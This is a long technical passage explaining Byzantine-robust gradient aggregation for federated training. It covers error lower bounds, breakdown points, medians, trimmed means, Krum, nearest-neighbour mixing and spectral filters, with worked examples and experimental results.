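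A sub-Gaussian distribution has tails that fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. The probability beyond t standard deviations is therefore at most about e^(−t²/2), so a fraction ε of the distribution can lie no further out than about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations. The resulting shift in the mean is of order ε√log(1/ε) standard deviations.

For a Gaussian with known covariance, the exact shape of the distribution is known, and the server could detect extra probability in the tails. The adversary therefore has to imitate another Gaussian with a different mean. Two Gaussians with unit variance whose means are a small distance δ apart differ in about 0.4δ of their probability, so δ can only be proportional to ε. This limit holds even in Huber's contamination model, where a weaker adversary adds false samples without seeing the honest ones. It chooses the false samples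 so that the two mixtures of honest and false data have exactly the same distribution.

Intermediate cases arise when the k-th central moment is bounded. The same calculation then allows t up to about ε^(−1/k), which gives a shift of ε^(1−1/k). Setting k = 2 recovers √ε. The table below compares the rates for unit variance, without constant factors.

| Assumption on honest vectors | Unavoidable error | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
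|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.0056 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.0026 |
| Gaussian | ε | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

According to Diakonikolas and Kane, these rates are optimal up to constant factors, given enough samples. For gradients of language models, the rows with smaller errors look doubtful because the gradient norms follow a power law. Averaging over many examples makes a client's sampling noise more Gaussian, but it does not make real differences between clients more Gaussian. The √ε rate is therefore safer to plan with, though it still assumes a finite variance.

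### The sampling term

The rates in the table leave out an error that exists without any adversary. The average of n draws from a Gaussian with unit variance in each of d directions misses μ by about √(d/n), and no estimator can improve on this order. The full rate for a Gaussian is therefore about

ε + √(d/n)

and the other rates need a similar term. For a thousand clients and a billion parameters, √(d/n) is 1,000, while ε might be 0.01. To make the sampling term as small as ε, one needs about d/ε² draws, which is ten trillion in this case. Under bounded covariance the target is only √ε, and about d/ε draws suffice up to logarithmic factors, but that is still a hundred billion.

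In federated training, the number of clients n is far smaller than d, so √(d/n) is large. But the server's target is the average of the vectors that the honest clients sent, not the true mean. This average already contains the sampling error, which would be present even without Byzantine clients. So perhaps the √(d/n) disappears when we measure the distance to the honest mean, and only the ε remains.

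It does not disappear entirely. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, study how far an estimator's output can move when an adversary changes a share ε of a random sample. They prove that any estimator with the optimal accuracy √(d/n) on clean Gaussian data can be moved by at least order

ε + √(εd/n)

An adversary can cause the √(εd/n) term by picking εn clients at random and replacing their vectors with fresh draws from the same distribution. Replacing f = εn vectors changes their sum by about √(2fd), so the plain average moves by about √(2fd)/n = √(2εd/n). Such replacements also affect more sophisticated estimators, because an estimator has to respond to the sample to be accurate. To cause the ε term, the adversary has to bias the sample, for example by making it look like a sample from a Gaussian with a slightly different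 mean.

This implies a lower bound on an aggregator's error. Suppose an aggregator's output is always within r of the honest mean, whichever n − f clients are honest. If an adversary changes f vectors in a clean sample, the outputs before and after the change must both be within r of the mean of the n − f unchanged vectors, so they are at most 2r apart. Therefore r is at least half the distance the adversary can move the output.

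With a thousand clients, a billion parameters and ε = 0.01, r is at least of order 100. This is a tenth of the sampling error but ten thousand times the ε term alone.

Iverson and colleagues also show that an estimator built on recent work by Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. This estimator is too slow to compute in practice, and the efficient version has a weaker guarantee.

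### What efficient algorithms can reach

The limits so far come from how much information the data contain, so they would hold even for a server with unlimited computing power. A practical method must also run in a reasonable time. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that reaches an error of order ε. It takes the median of the data along many directions, then solves a linear program to find a point that agrees with all of these medians. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, so the method is too slow to run even for a few hundred parameters.

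Polynomial-time algorithms for Gaussian data reach an error of ε√log(1/ε) under strong contamination, and there is evidence that they cannot do better. Diakonikolas and Kane report a theorem about statistical query algorithms. These algorithms ask for the average of a function over the data distribution and receive an answer correct up to a small tolerance, but never see individual samples. Any such algorithm that improves on ε√log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor needs more than polynomial time.

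Many standard estimation methods work this way or have a version that does, so the theorem applies widely. But it does not cover every algorithm, so it does not prove that the task is computationally hard. The result also depends on the adversary being able to remove honest samples. If the adversary can only add false ones, a more elaborate algorithm achieves an error of order ε in polynomial time.

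The gap is small in practice. The factor √log(1/ε) is about 2.1 for ε = 0.01 and only 3.7 for one Byzantine client in a million. Under bounded covariance, efficient algorithms, including spectral filters, reach the optimal √ε up to a constant factor. These results suggest that, for gradients, limited information is a bigger obstacle than limited computing time, at least if "efficient" only means polynomial time.

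### The breakdown point under heterogeneity

In training, honest clients can also disagree because some may have no data that bear on a given parameter, and this makes Byzantine clients more powerful. Suppose there are four clients, one of them Byzantine, and the model has a single parameter θ. Client 1 has the loss (θ − z)²/2 and client 4 has the loss θ²/2. Clients 2 and 3 have losses that do not depend on θ, as might happen if θ only affects words that they never use.

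The honest average loss is lowest at θ = z if client 4 is Byzantine, and at θ = 0 if client 1 is. Both clients behave consistently in every round, so the server cannot tell which one is Byzantine. Any θ it chooses is at least |z|/2 from one of the two optima. Since z can be arbitrarily large, so can the error, even though three quarters of the clients are honest.

The usual heterogeneity condition does not rule this out. If clients 1, 2 and 3 are honest, their gradients are θ − z, 0 and 0. The mean is (θ − z)/3 and the total variance is 2(θ − z)²/9, which is twice the squared mean. The same ratio holds if clients 2, 3 and 4 are honest. In both cases, the honest clients therefore satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B² = 2.

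With f clients on each side and n − 2f indifferent clients in the middle, the ratio becomes (n − 2f)/f. No method can guarantee any error bound once B² is at least this large, which is the same as saying that

f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues established this breakdown point in *Robust Distributed Learning*. It equals one half for B = 0 and one quarter for B² = 2. Byzantine clients only need to match the number of honest clients whose data bear on the parameter in question, not the total number of honest clients.

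Below the breakdown point, the middle clients cannot be completely indifferent without violating the heterogeneity condition. In their proof, Allouah and colleagues give these clients a shallow quadratic loss and choose its curvature and the distance between the two optima together, so that the error is as large as the condition allows. For any method that has to work for all smooth, strongly convex losses with heterogeneity (G, B), this yields

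‖honest mean gradient‖² ≥ (G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

for at least one collection of losses.

Suppose n = 100 and B² = 5, so that the breakdown point is 1/7. With ten Byzantine clients the bound is G²/12. With fourteen it is 1.75G², which is 21 times as large, and with fifteen there is no guarantee. Because the bound rises so steeply just before the breakdown point, misjudging the number of Byzantine clients by a few may leave the server with no protection.

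For B = 0 and ten Byzantine clients, the formula gives a lower bound of G²/32. The list of ninety zeros and ten ones gives the same value when the server outputs the compromise value 1/18. The list with ten values at −1 and ten at 1 rules out that compromise and raises the bound to G²/8, so the formula's factor of a quarter is not always necessary.

Gradient descent would come close to these limits with an aggregator whose κ was exactly f/(n − 2f). The plateau would be at most G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), four times the lower bound, and training would tolerate Byzantine clients right up to the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues know of no aggregator with such a small κ. With ten Byzantine clients out of a hundred, the lower bound allows a guarantee whenever B² is below 8, but the trimmed mean's proven κ of 0.84 gives one only if B² is below about 1.2.

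For methods that use noisy gradients and a robust aggregator, Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the Byzantine error, the part of the gradient's length that more computation cannot remove. The bound is proportional to G, to the square root of the Byzantine share, and to a factor that depends on the aggregator's quality. Their method matches this bound up to a constant for non-convex losses, but its guarantee for strongly convex losses is worse by a factor of the square root of the condition number L/μ.

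### Experiments on the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues looked for a breakdown point below one half by training a logistic regression model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each of the ten honest clients held images of only one digit. Between one and nine Byzantine clients sent gradients with their signs reversed. The server first mixed each vector with its nearest neighbours and then applied one of four rules: a trimmed mean, a coordinate-wise median, a geometric median or Krum, which picks the vector closest to its neighbours. All four failed to converge once there were four or more Byzantine clients, which is more than a quarter of the total.

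The experiment supports the claim that heterogeneity can lower the breakdown point well below one half, but it is a weaker test of the formula. A threshold of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but Allouah and colleagues say B is hard to determine for this task and estimate it only heuristically. The four rules may also have failed at a point where a better aggregator would still have worked.

Extreme heterogeneity does not always cause such early failure. In a least-squares problem, the same researchers gave each of seven honest clients a single data point and added three Byzantine clients, so 30 percent of the clients were Byzantine. Robust gradient descent with mixing and a trimmed mean still trained successfully against four attacks, although the Byzantine clients slowed it.

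In a larger version with twenty honest clients, Allouah and colleagues could calculate the constants exactly and compare their upper bound with the measured loss. The two curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale, and the bound was most accurate when there were few Byzantine clients. When more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the bound on the final loss was higher than the initial loss and therefore useless as a guarantee. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

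For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the heterogeneity condition always holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest clients' losses and μ measures how sharply the honest clients' average loss rises away from its minimum. The actual B for a given set of clients may be much smaller than this worst-case value.

### Why identical data escape the bound

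All these lower bounds apply only when honest clients disagree. Suppose that ninety honest clients out of a hundred send exactly the same vector v. Any other group of ninety contains at least eighty copies of v and, unless the Byzantine clients also sent v, at least one different vector. A server that knows that honest clients agree can rule this group out. Only one candidate for the honest mean remains, so the two-scenario argument fails. This holds for any honest majority and any number of parameters.

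Real clients with the same data distribution do not send identical vectors, because each holds a finite sample. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite several proofs that robust training succeeds in this case if most clients are honest and each has enough data. The Gaussian calculation gives an idea of how much is enough. If a client averages the gradients of m examples, the standard deviation of its noise falls by a factor of √m, and so does the distance by which Byzantine clients can move the result. With a thousand clients, a billion parameters and ε = 0.01, that distance was about 100 times the standard deviation of one coordinate. If that is the standard deviation for a single example's gradient, the distance falls to about 3 times it when each client has a thousand examples, and to 0.1 times it when each has a million. Few phone users produce a million training examples, but a hospital or a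 company might. Clients that take part in many rounds can also reduce their noise further with momentum.

More data does not remove real differences between clients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider such differences normal for large models trained on what users write, and they warn that theorems that assume identical distributions can be very misleading about the security of these models.

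## Why do medians and trimmed means get worse as the dimension grows?

Medians and trimmed means have a weakness beyond the limits in the last section, which apply to every aggregator. A false vector can differ from the honest mean by a small amount in every coordinate, so that no single coordinate looks suspicious, but over thousands of coordinates these small errors add up to a large distance.

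### Four simple aggregators

The honest gradients are again (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2), whose mean is (3, 1), and the false vector is again (−27, −9).

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The first coordinates, sorted, are −27, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so their median is 2. The second coordinates, sorted, are −9, −1, 0, 2 and 3, so their median is 0. The output is (2, 0), a vector that no client sent.

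The coordinate-wise trimmed mean averages the middle n − 2f values in each coordinate. With f = 1, the first coordinate is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.33 and the second is (−1 + 0 + 2)/3 ≈ 0.33.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n vectors. Because these distances aren't squared, as they are for the mean, every vector pulls on the estimate with the same strength, however far away it is. Moving the false vector ten times further out therefore barely changes the result. The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it step by step.

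Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, outputs one of the submitted vectors. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, analyses a version in which the server adds up the squared distances from each vector to its n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself, and picks the vector with the smallest sum. Here (4, 0) and (2, 2) tie with a sum of 28, against 52 for the other two honest vectors. Leaving out the f most distant vectors stops the collusion described earlier, in which one client's absurd vector made its partner's vector look central.

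| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−3, −1) | 6.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 0) | 1.4 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (2.33, 0.33) | 0.9 |
| Geometric median | about (2.2, 0.9) | 0.8 |
| Krum | (4, 0) or (2, 2) | 1.4 |

All four rules work well here, and their running time grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

### How small errors add up

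If the server knows only that the variance is bounded, it cannot determine the mean of a single coordinate more accurately than to about √ε standard deviations. A rule that treats the coordinates separately can make an error of this size in each of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, d such errors add up to a distance of

√(ε + ε + … + ε) = √(εd)

Suppose a model has d = 10,000 parameters, a fraction ε = 0.05 of the clients are Byzantine, and the honest vectors have independent coordinates with variance 1. There are many more clients than parameters, so the variance is about 1 in every other direction too. Ignoring constants, the √(εd) bound is about 22, while a dimension-free bound of √ε is about 0.22.

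The trimmed mean can be this far off. Let each coordinate of an honest vector be √20 ≈ 4.5 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 0.22 and a variance of 0.95. The Byzantine clients all send the zero vector, so about 4.75 percent of the values in each coordinate are 4.5 and the rest are 0. The trimmed mean discards the largest 5 percent, including every 4.5, and outputs zero. Its error is 0.22 in each coordinate and 22 overall.

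Most of this error comes from the trimming. The plain average would have an error of only about 1.1, although a single long vector could make its error very large. The coordinate-wise median also outputs zero, so it has the same error as the trimmed mean.

Medians do better on Gaussian data, where the mean and the median of each coordinate coincide. If 5 percent of the clients send high values, the median rises to the 52.6th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.066 standard deviations above the mean. Over 10,000 coordinates, the total distance is still 6.6 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane give the order of this error as ε√d and note that even unlimited samples do not remove it.

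To cause this error, the Byzantine clients could all send a vector with 0.1 in every coordinate, measured from the honest mean. This vector is only 10 away from the honest mean, while a typical honest vector is 100 away, because its squared distance is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1. A server that flagged the vectors farthest from the mean would therefore flag honest vectors before false ones. The false vectors stand out only along the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is the kind of direction spectral filters search for. Along it, the honest vectors have a standard deviation of 1 and the false ones lie ten standard deviations from the mean.

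The geometric median does not treat coordinates separately, but its error is also of order ε√d if all the false vectors lie in the same direction. At the honest mean, the pulls of the honest vectors cancel. If the estimate moves a distance s away, each honest vector pulls it back with a strength of only about s/100, because the vector is 100 away and nearly perpendicular to the shift. The 5 percent of vectors that are false each pull with strength 1. These pulls balance when 0.95 · s/100 = 0.05, so s is about 5.3.

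Krum does even worse in this example. Any honest vector it selects is about 100 from the honest mean, so its error is large even without Byzantine clients. Krum can also select a false vector over the honest ones, because a false vector at a distance of 90 from the honest mean is only about 135 from a typical honest vector, while two honest vectors are typically about 141 apart.

### Two ways to measure the same error

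These examples are consistent with the bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient κ, even though that bound does not contain d and has the same order as the lower bound for any aggregator. κ is defined relative to the total variance, which itself grows with the number of coordinates. Lee and colleagues instead measure error against the largest directional variance, and they class the trimmed mean, along with the two medians, as a "weak" aggregator because its error can then grow in proportion to √d.

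Suppose a rule for single numbers guarantees a squared error of at most κ times the variance. Applying it to each of the d coordinates and adding the inequalities bounds the squared distance from the honest mean by κ times the total variance. The coordinate-wise rule therefore has the same κ in any dimension, but the distance this allows grows as more coordinates add variance.

With 5 percent Byzantine clients, the trimmed mean's κ is at most about 0.35. The next table applies this value to honest vectors whose total variance of 10,000 is spread over 10,000 directions in different ways. The last column gives the error bound for a hypothetical aggregator, calculated as the same coefficient times the largest variance in any single direction.

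| How the variance is spread | Largest directional variance | Bound from total variance | Bound from largest directional variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 10,000 | 59 | 59 |
| Half in one direction, the rest spread evenly | 5,000 | 59 | 42 |
| Evenly over all directions | 1 | 59 | 0.59 |

The two measures nearly agree when most of the variance lies in one direction and differ most when it is spread evenly. To tell how much accuracy a trimmed mean loses, one therefore needs the ratio of the two variances for the particular gradients as well as the number of parameters.

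This ratio cannot exceed n − f − 1, so with a hundred honest clients the two error bounds differ by a factor of at most about 10, even in a model with a billion parameters. The factor of √d, over 30,000 for such a model, can arise only if there are more honest clients than parameters.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* that a coefficient of κ against the total variance implies one of at most d · κ against the largest directional variance. An aggregator that is optimal by the first measure may therefore be far from optimal by the second. Most of these researchers also wrote *Fixing by Mixing*, so the two views come from largely the same group.

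The difference matters in the privacy paper because its clients add random noise to their gradients to hide their data from the server. The two measures differ most when the noise has the same variance in every coordinate, as it does here. If the server uses a coordinate-wise or geometric median, the proven bound on the combined error from privacy and robustness contains an extra factor of d.

To remove this factor, the researchers propose smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server considers every group of n − f vectors, computes each group's largest directional variance, and averages the group for which it is smallest. A group with false vectors far out in one direction has a large variance in that direction, so the server passes it over. Against the largest directional variance, SMEA has a coefficient of at most

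4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

With 5 percent Byzantine clients and variance 1 in every direction, SMEA limits the error to about 0.48 in any dimension. The server does not need to know the distribution of the honest vectors. But with 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, it would have to examine over 17 trillion groups, so SMEA is mainly useful as proof that a dimension-free guarantee is possible.

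Gaucher and colleagues also note that the usual definition of κ hides the role of the dimension. Their analysis, which treats robust aggregation as an inexact gradient, also works with dimension-free bounds, so the training theory does not require the total variance.

### How the coefficients compare

The total variance is still useful for comparing simple aggregators. The table lists the coefficients proved in *Fixing by Mixing* and a newer rule from Gaucher and colleagues, which is related to the classical Huber estimator. A Huber-type rule treats nearby vectors the way the mean does but limits the influence of distant ones.

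| Aggregator | Proven upper bound on κ | One Byzantine client in 100 | Ten in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.062 | 0.84 |
| Huber-type rule | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.021 | 0.29 |
| Lower bound for any aggregator | f/(n − 2f) | 0.010 | 0.125 |

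For the medians and Krum, κ stays above a constant even when only one client is Byzantine. Suppose that 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send 1, and a single Byzantine client also sends 1. The honest values have mean 0 and variance 1. The medians and Krum all output 1, the value the majority sent, so one Byzantine client in 101 is enough to put the result one standard deviation from the honest mean. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end and averages the remaining 49 values of −1 and 50 values of 1, which gives about 0.01.

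In training, a constant κ keeps the plateau high even if the share of Byzantine clients is tiny. For the trimmed mean and the Huber-type rule, the plateau shrinks with that share. When ten clients in a hundred are Byzantine, the Huber-type rule comes within a factor of about 2.3 of the lower bound. At that share, robust gradient descent has a guarantee for B² up to 3.5 with the Huber-type rule, compared with about 1.2 with the trimmed mean. But the Huber-type rule's guarantee requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine, while the other rules have one for any share below half.

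### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a step before aggregation that reduces the coefficient of the medians and Krum to order f/n. The server replaces each of the n vectors with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting itself. It then applies a median, Krum or another aggregator to the n averages.

In the five-client example, each average contains four vectors. The false vector (−27, −9) is the furthest from every honest vector, so the server replaces each of the four honest vectors with their mean, (3, 1). It replaces the false vector with (−5, −2), the average of that vector and its three nearest neighbours, (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2). Four of the five vectors are now identical, so all four simple rules return the honest mean exactly.

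A less obvious false vector can get into the honest clients' averages, but then it has to be close to them. Let x be an honest client's vector. Its n − f nearest vectors and the n − f honest vectors form two groups of equal size that differ in at most f members. The average of the neighbours can miss the honest mean only because false vectors have taken the place of honest ones, and the ranking by distance limits how far from x those false vectors can be. Allouah and colleagues show that the squared error of this average is at most

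4f/(n − f) · (average squared distance from x to the honest vectors)

Averaged over all honest x, the squared distance in this formula is twice the total variance. After mixing, the honest clients' vectors therefore have an average squared distance from the honest mean of at most 8f/(n − f) times the original total variance. An aggregator with coefficient κ then adds its own error, and the combination has a coefficient of at most

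8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

The theorem is most useful when Byzantine clients are rare. With one Byzantine client in a hundred, mixing reduces the proven coefficient of the medians from 4.1 to 0.41 and that of Krum from 6.1 to 0.57. With ten in a hundred, it improves neither, and the medians' coefficient rises from 5.1 to 5.4. The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of order f/n, and mixing raises its proven value in both cases, from 0.062 to 0.086 with one Byzantine client and from 0.84 to 1.64 with ten.

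Mixing compares every pair of clients, so the computation grows with dn². This is manageable for a few dozen clients, and it remains linear in the number of parameters, d. Gaucher and colleagues have since generalised the mixing step.

Bucketing, an older preliminary step, groups vectors at random instead of by distance. The server shuffles the vectors, divides them into buckets of size s, averages each bucket and aggregates the averages. This reduces the variance of the honest vectors in expectation, and the error averaged over the shuffles can be of the optimal order. But an unlucky shuffle may put similar vectors together, and then the averages vary as much as the original vectors did. Mixing is deterministic, so its guarantee holds in every round.

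Bucketing can also increase the share of Byzantine inputs, because one false vector is enough to corrupt a whole bucket. If every false vector lands in a different bucket, the share rises by a factor of s, the bucket size, so the server has to keep s at or below n/(2f). With n = 17 clients, f = 4 of them Byzantine, the largest possible bucket size is two, which gives nine buckets, four of them possibly corrupt. A trimmed mean then has to discard the four highest and four lowest values and keep one, so it equals the median.

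### Experiments with mixing

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Four of their 17 clients (24 percent) were Byzantine, and the honest clients had very different mixtures of digits. The clients trained a small convolutional network for 800 steps with client momentum. With plain averaging and no Byzantine clients, the network reached 98 percent accuracy.

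The Byzantine clients tried five attacks. In one, called A Little Is Enough, they added a multiple of each coordinate's standard deviation to the honest mean, which creates the small, widespread shift described above. In two others, they sent a negative or rescaled copy of the honest mean. In the last two, they trained on swapped labels or copied one honest client. The table shows each method's accuracy under its most damaging attack, averaged over five runs.

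| Aggregator | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Mixing gave every aggregator its highest worst-case accuracy, but not its highest accuracy under every attack. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92 percent accuracy alone and 81 percent after mixing. With the geometric median, bucketing was more accurate than mixing under three of the other attacks, but its accuracy fell below 45 percent under the remaining two.

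The theorem does not explain these gains. With four Byzantine clients out of 17, mixing weakens the guarantee for the coordinate-wise median, raising its proven coefficient from 8.3 to 23, yet the median's worst accuracy rose from 19 to 75 percent. The trimmed mean also improved greatly, even though its coefficient already had the optimal order. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average cases instead of worst cases might explain the gains.

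The accuracies are also somewhat overstated, because they are the highest values reached during the 800 steps, and a server without a trustworthy test set could not determine when to stop training. With 13 honest clients, the total variance can be at most 12 times the largest directional variance, so the experiment could not show much of the effect of dimension.

The researchers also used CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 17 clients, two of them Byzantine (12 percent), and 2,000 training steps. Under the A Little Is Enough attack with moderately different data across clients, bucketing followed by either the geometric or the coordinate-wise median ended near 10 percent accuracy, no better than random guessing. With more similar data, bucketing with the geometric median barely reached 30 percent, and bucketing with the coordinate-wise median stayed at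 10 percent. Mixing did much better in both settings. Both methods withstood label swapping, a much weaker attack. The aggregation error, measured relative to the standard deviation of the honest vectors, was consistently lower with mixing than with bucketing in the two attacks the researchers plotted.

### Mixing in high dimensions

Mixing improves the dependence on the share of Byzantine clients, but its guarantee still depends on the total variance. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 parameters, 5 percent Byzantine clients and variance 1 in every direction, the Byzantine clients can all send the same vector, at a distance of 90 from the honest mean. This vector is about 135 from a typical honest vector, while honest vectors are about 141 from each other, so nearly every honest client's neighbours include all the false vectors. These make up f/(n − f), or about 5.3 percent, of each average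 and shift it by about 4.7. Since nearly all the honest clients' averages shift in the same direction, a median or trimmed mean applied afterwards can't correct the error.

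## How do spectral filters remove the dimension from the bound?

A false vector that differs slightly from the honest mean in every coordinate stands out along one direction, but the server isn't given that direction. To keep its error from growing with the number of parameters, an estimator therefore has to account for every direction.

### The Tukey median

The statistician John Tukey proposed an estimator of this kind in the 1970s. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the vectors that any hyperplane through it (in two dimensions, a line) leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point, which for single numbers is the ordinary median.

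For Gaussian vectors, the error of the Tukey median stays small in any dimension. Suppose 5 percent of the clients are Byzantine and there are many more clients than parameters. Every hyperplane through the honest mean has about half of the honest vectors on each side, so the honest mean has a depth of at least about 47.5 percent, and the Tukey median is at least as deep. Suppose the Tukey median lies s standard deviations from the honest mean. The hyperplane through it, perpendicular to the line joining the two, has on its far side at most the 5 percent of Byzantine vectors plus the honest vectors beyond s. These honest vectors must therefore make up at least about 42.5 percent of the total, which requires s to be at most about 0.13. With 10,000 parameters, the coordinate-wise median could be off by 6.6 standard deviations in the same setting.

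Diakonikolas and Kane note that computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to do it in polynomial time. They add that the known shortcuts lose accuracy as the dimension grows. Other classical estimators with good guarantees have the same problem. In 1997 Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, complained that the recently proposed methods seemed unusable even for a regression with 2,000 observations and 50 variables.

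### Two algorithms from 2016

Two groups independently avoided this problem by assuming that the honest data come from a well-behaved distribution. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not depend on d. Earlier efficient methods tolerated a smaller share of false samples as the dimension grew. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) came close, with an error that grows as √log d. For a billion parameters that factor is about 4.6, whereas √d is over 30,000.

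The method of Lai and colleagues halves the dimension repeatedly. The server first discards vectors that are very far from the coordinate-wise median. It then computes the covariance matrix and uses it to split the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half, false vectors cannot have moved the average far, so the server keeps the plain average there. It repeats the procedure in the high-variance half until only one dimension is left, where it takes the median. A billion dimensions need about 30 halvings. Because the errors lie in perpendicular subspaces, 30 errors of similar size combine to only √30 ≈ 5.5 times a single error. Lai and colleagues report that their code handles 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

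### How a shifted mean shows up in the variance

Both algorithms exploit the fact that false vectors can't shift the average far in some direction without increasing the variance in that direction. Let v be any direction, and let t be the distance along v between the mean of the Byzantine vectors and the honest mean. The variance of all n vectors along v is then

(1 − ε) · honest variance + ε · Byzantine variance + ε(1 − ε) · t²

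The Byzantine vectors make up a share ε of the total, so they shift the plain average by s = εt. Substituting t = s/ε turns the last term into

(1 − ε) · s²/ε

which is about s²/ε when ε is small. A few vectors have to lie far out to move the average, and their distance enters the variance squared. If 5 percent of the clients shift the average by 1, they add 19 to the variance.

The inequality is more useful in reverse. If the largest directional variance of all the received vectors is λ, then the shift is at most

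s ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε))

in every direction, and therefore overall. The server can compute λ without knowing who is honest. A small λ proves that the plain average is close to the honest mean, even if every Byzantine vector is still in it.

In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 parameters and 5 percent Byzantine clients, the false vectors lie 10 away from the honest mean along the diagonal, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 5.7. To keep the variance below 2, the attackers would have to place the false vectors within 4.7 of the honest mean, where they could shift the average by only about 0.24. This calculation does not depend on the number of parameters.

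False vectors in many different directions would raise the variance less but also do less harm. With a million clients, 50,000 false vectors of length 100 in random directions mostly cancel and move the average by about 0.02, compared with 5 if they all pointed the same way. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm only has to find the outliers that jointly pull the mean in one direction.

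### The filter

A spectral filter removes vectors until the variance of the rest is small enough in every direction to guarantee that their average is close to the true mean. It is named after the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the matrix's set of eigenvalues.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining vectors.
2. Find the direction v along which they vary most, and the variance λ along it.
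3. If λ is below a chosen threshold, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, give each vector a score, its squared distance from the mean along v. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 1.

The vector with the highest score is always removed, so the procedure ends after at most n rounds.

The earlier five-client example, with the false vector (−27, −9), shows one pass of the filter. The five vectors have a mean of (−3, −1) and vary most along the direction (0.95, 0.32), where their variance is 163.

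| Vector | Distance from the mean along v | Score | Probability of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 8.9 | 79 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 3.8 | 14 | 0.02 |
| (4, 0) | 7.0 | 48 | 0.08 |
| (2, 2) | 5.7 | 32 | 0.05 |
| (−27, −9) | −25.3 | 640 | 1 |

The filter is certain to remove the false vector, and on average it removes 0.27 honest ones. If each vector is removed or kept independently, all four honest vectors survive with 75 percent probability. Their largest directional variance is 4, which is less than the threshold of 10.7 (derived below), so the filter stops and returns the honest mean, (3, 1). If it also removes (5, 3), it returns about (2.3, 0.3), which is 0.9 from the honest mean.

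A more cautious attacker could send (−3, −2). The largest variance would then be 10.2, just below the threshold, so the filter would keep the false vector and return the plain average, (1.8, 0.4). That average is 1.3 from the honest mean, within the inequality's bound of 1.6.

### Why the filter removes more false vectors than honest ones

The expected number of vectors that the filter removes from a group is proportional to the group's total score. The scores of all n vectors add up to nλ. If σ² is the largest directional variance of the honest vectors, their scores add up to at most

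(1 − ε)n · (σ² + s²)

where the s² is there because the server measures distances from the shifted average. The variance inequality limits s² to ελ/(1 − ε), so the honest total is at most n((1 − ε)σ² + ελ). This is less than half of nλ whenever

λ > 2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε)

While the variance is above this threshold, the filter removes more false vectors than honest ones on average. With 5 percent Byzantine clients, the threshold is about 2.1 times the honest variance. In the five-client example, where ε = 0.2 and σ² = 4, it is 10.7. If the variance is below the threshold at the start, the squared error of the plain average is at most 2f/(n − 2f) times σ², twice the lower bound for any aggregator. Later rounds need a somewhat higher threshold because the filter may have removed some honest vectors by then.

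The server could still remove many honest vectors by chance. Diakonikolas and Kane bound this risk by tracking a sum, which here is the number of honest vectors removed plus the number of Byzantine vectors remaining. The sum starts at f, cannot become negative and does not rise on average. The probability that it ever reaches 3f is therefore at most one third. With 100 clients, five of them Byzantine, the server removes fewer than 15 of the 95 honest vectors with probability at least two thirds.

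The error from losing these vectors is limited for the same reason as the error from false vectors. If the filter removes a share η of the honest vectors, the mean of the rest moves by at most σ√(η/(1 − η)), which is about 0.42σ when it removes 14 of 95. Both errors are therefore of order σ√ε, with no factor of d.

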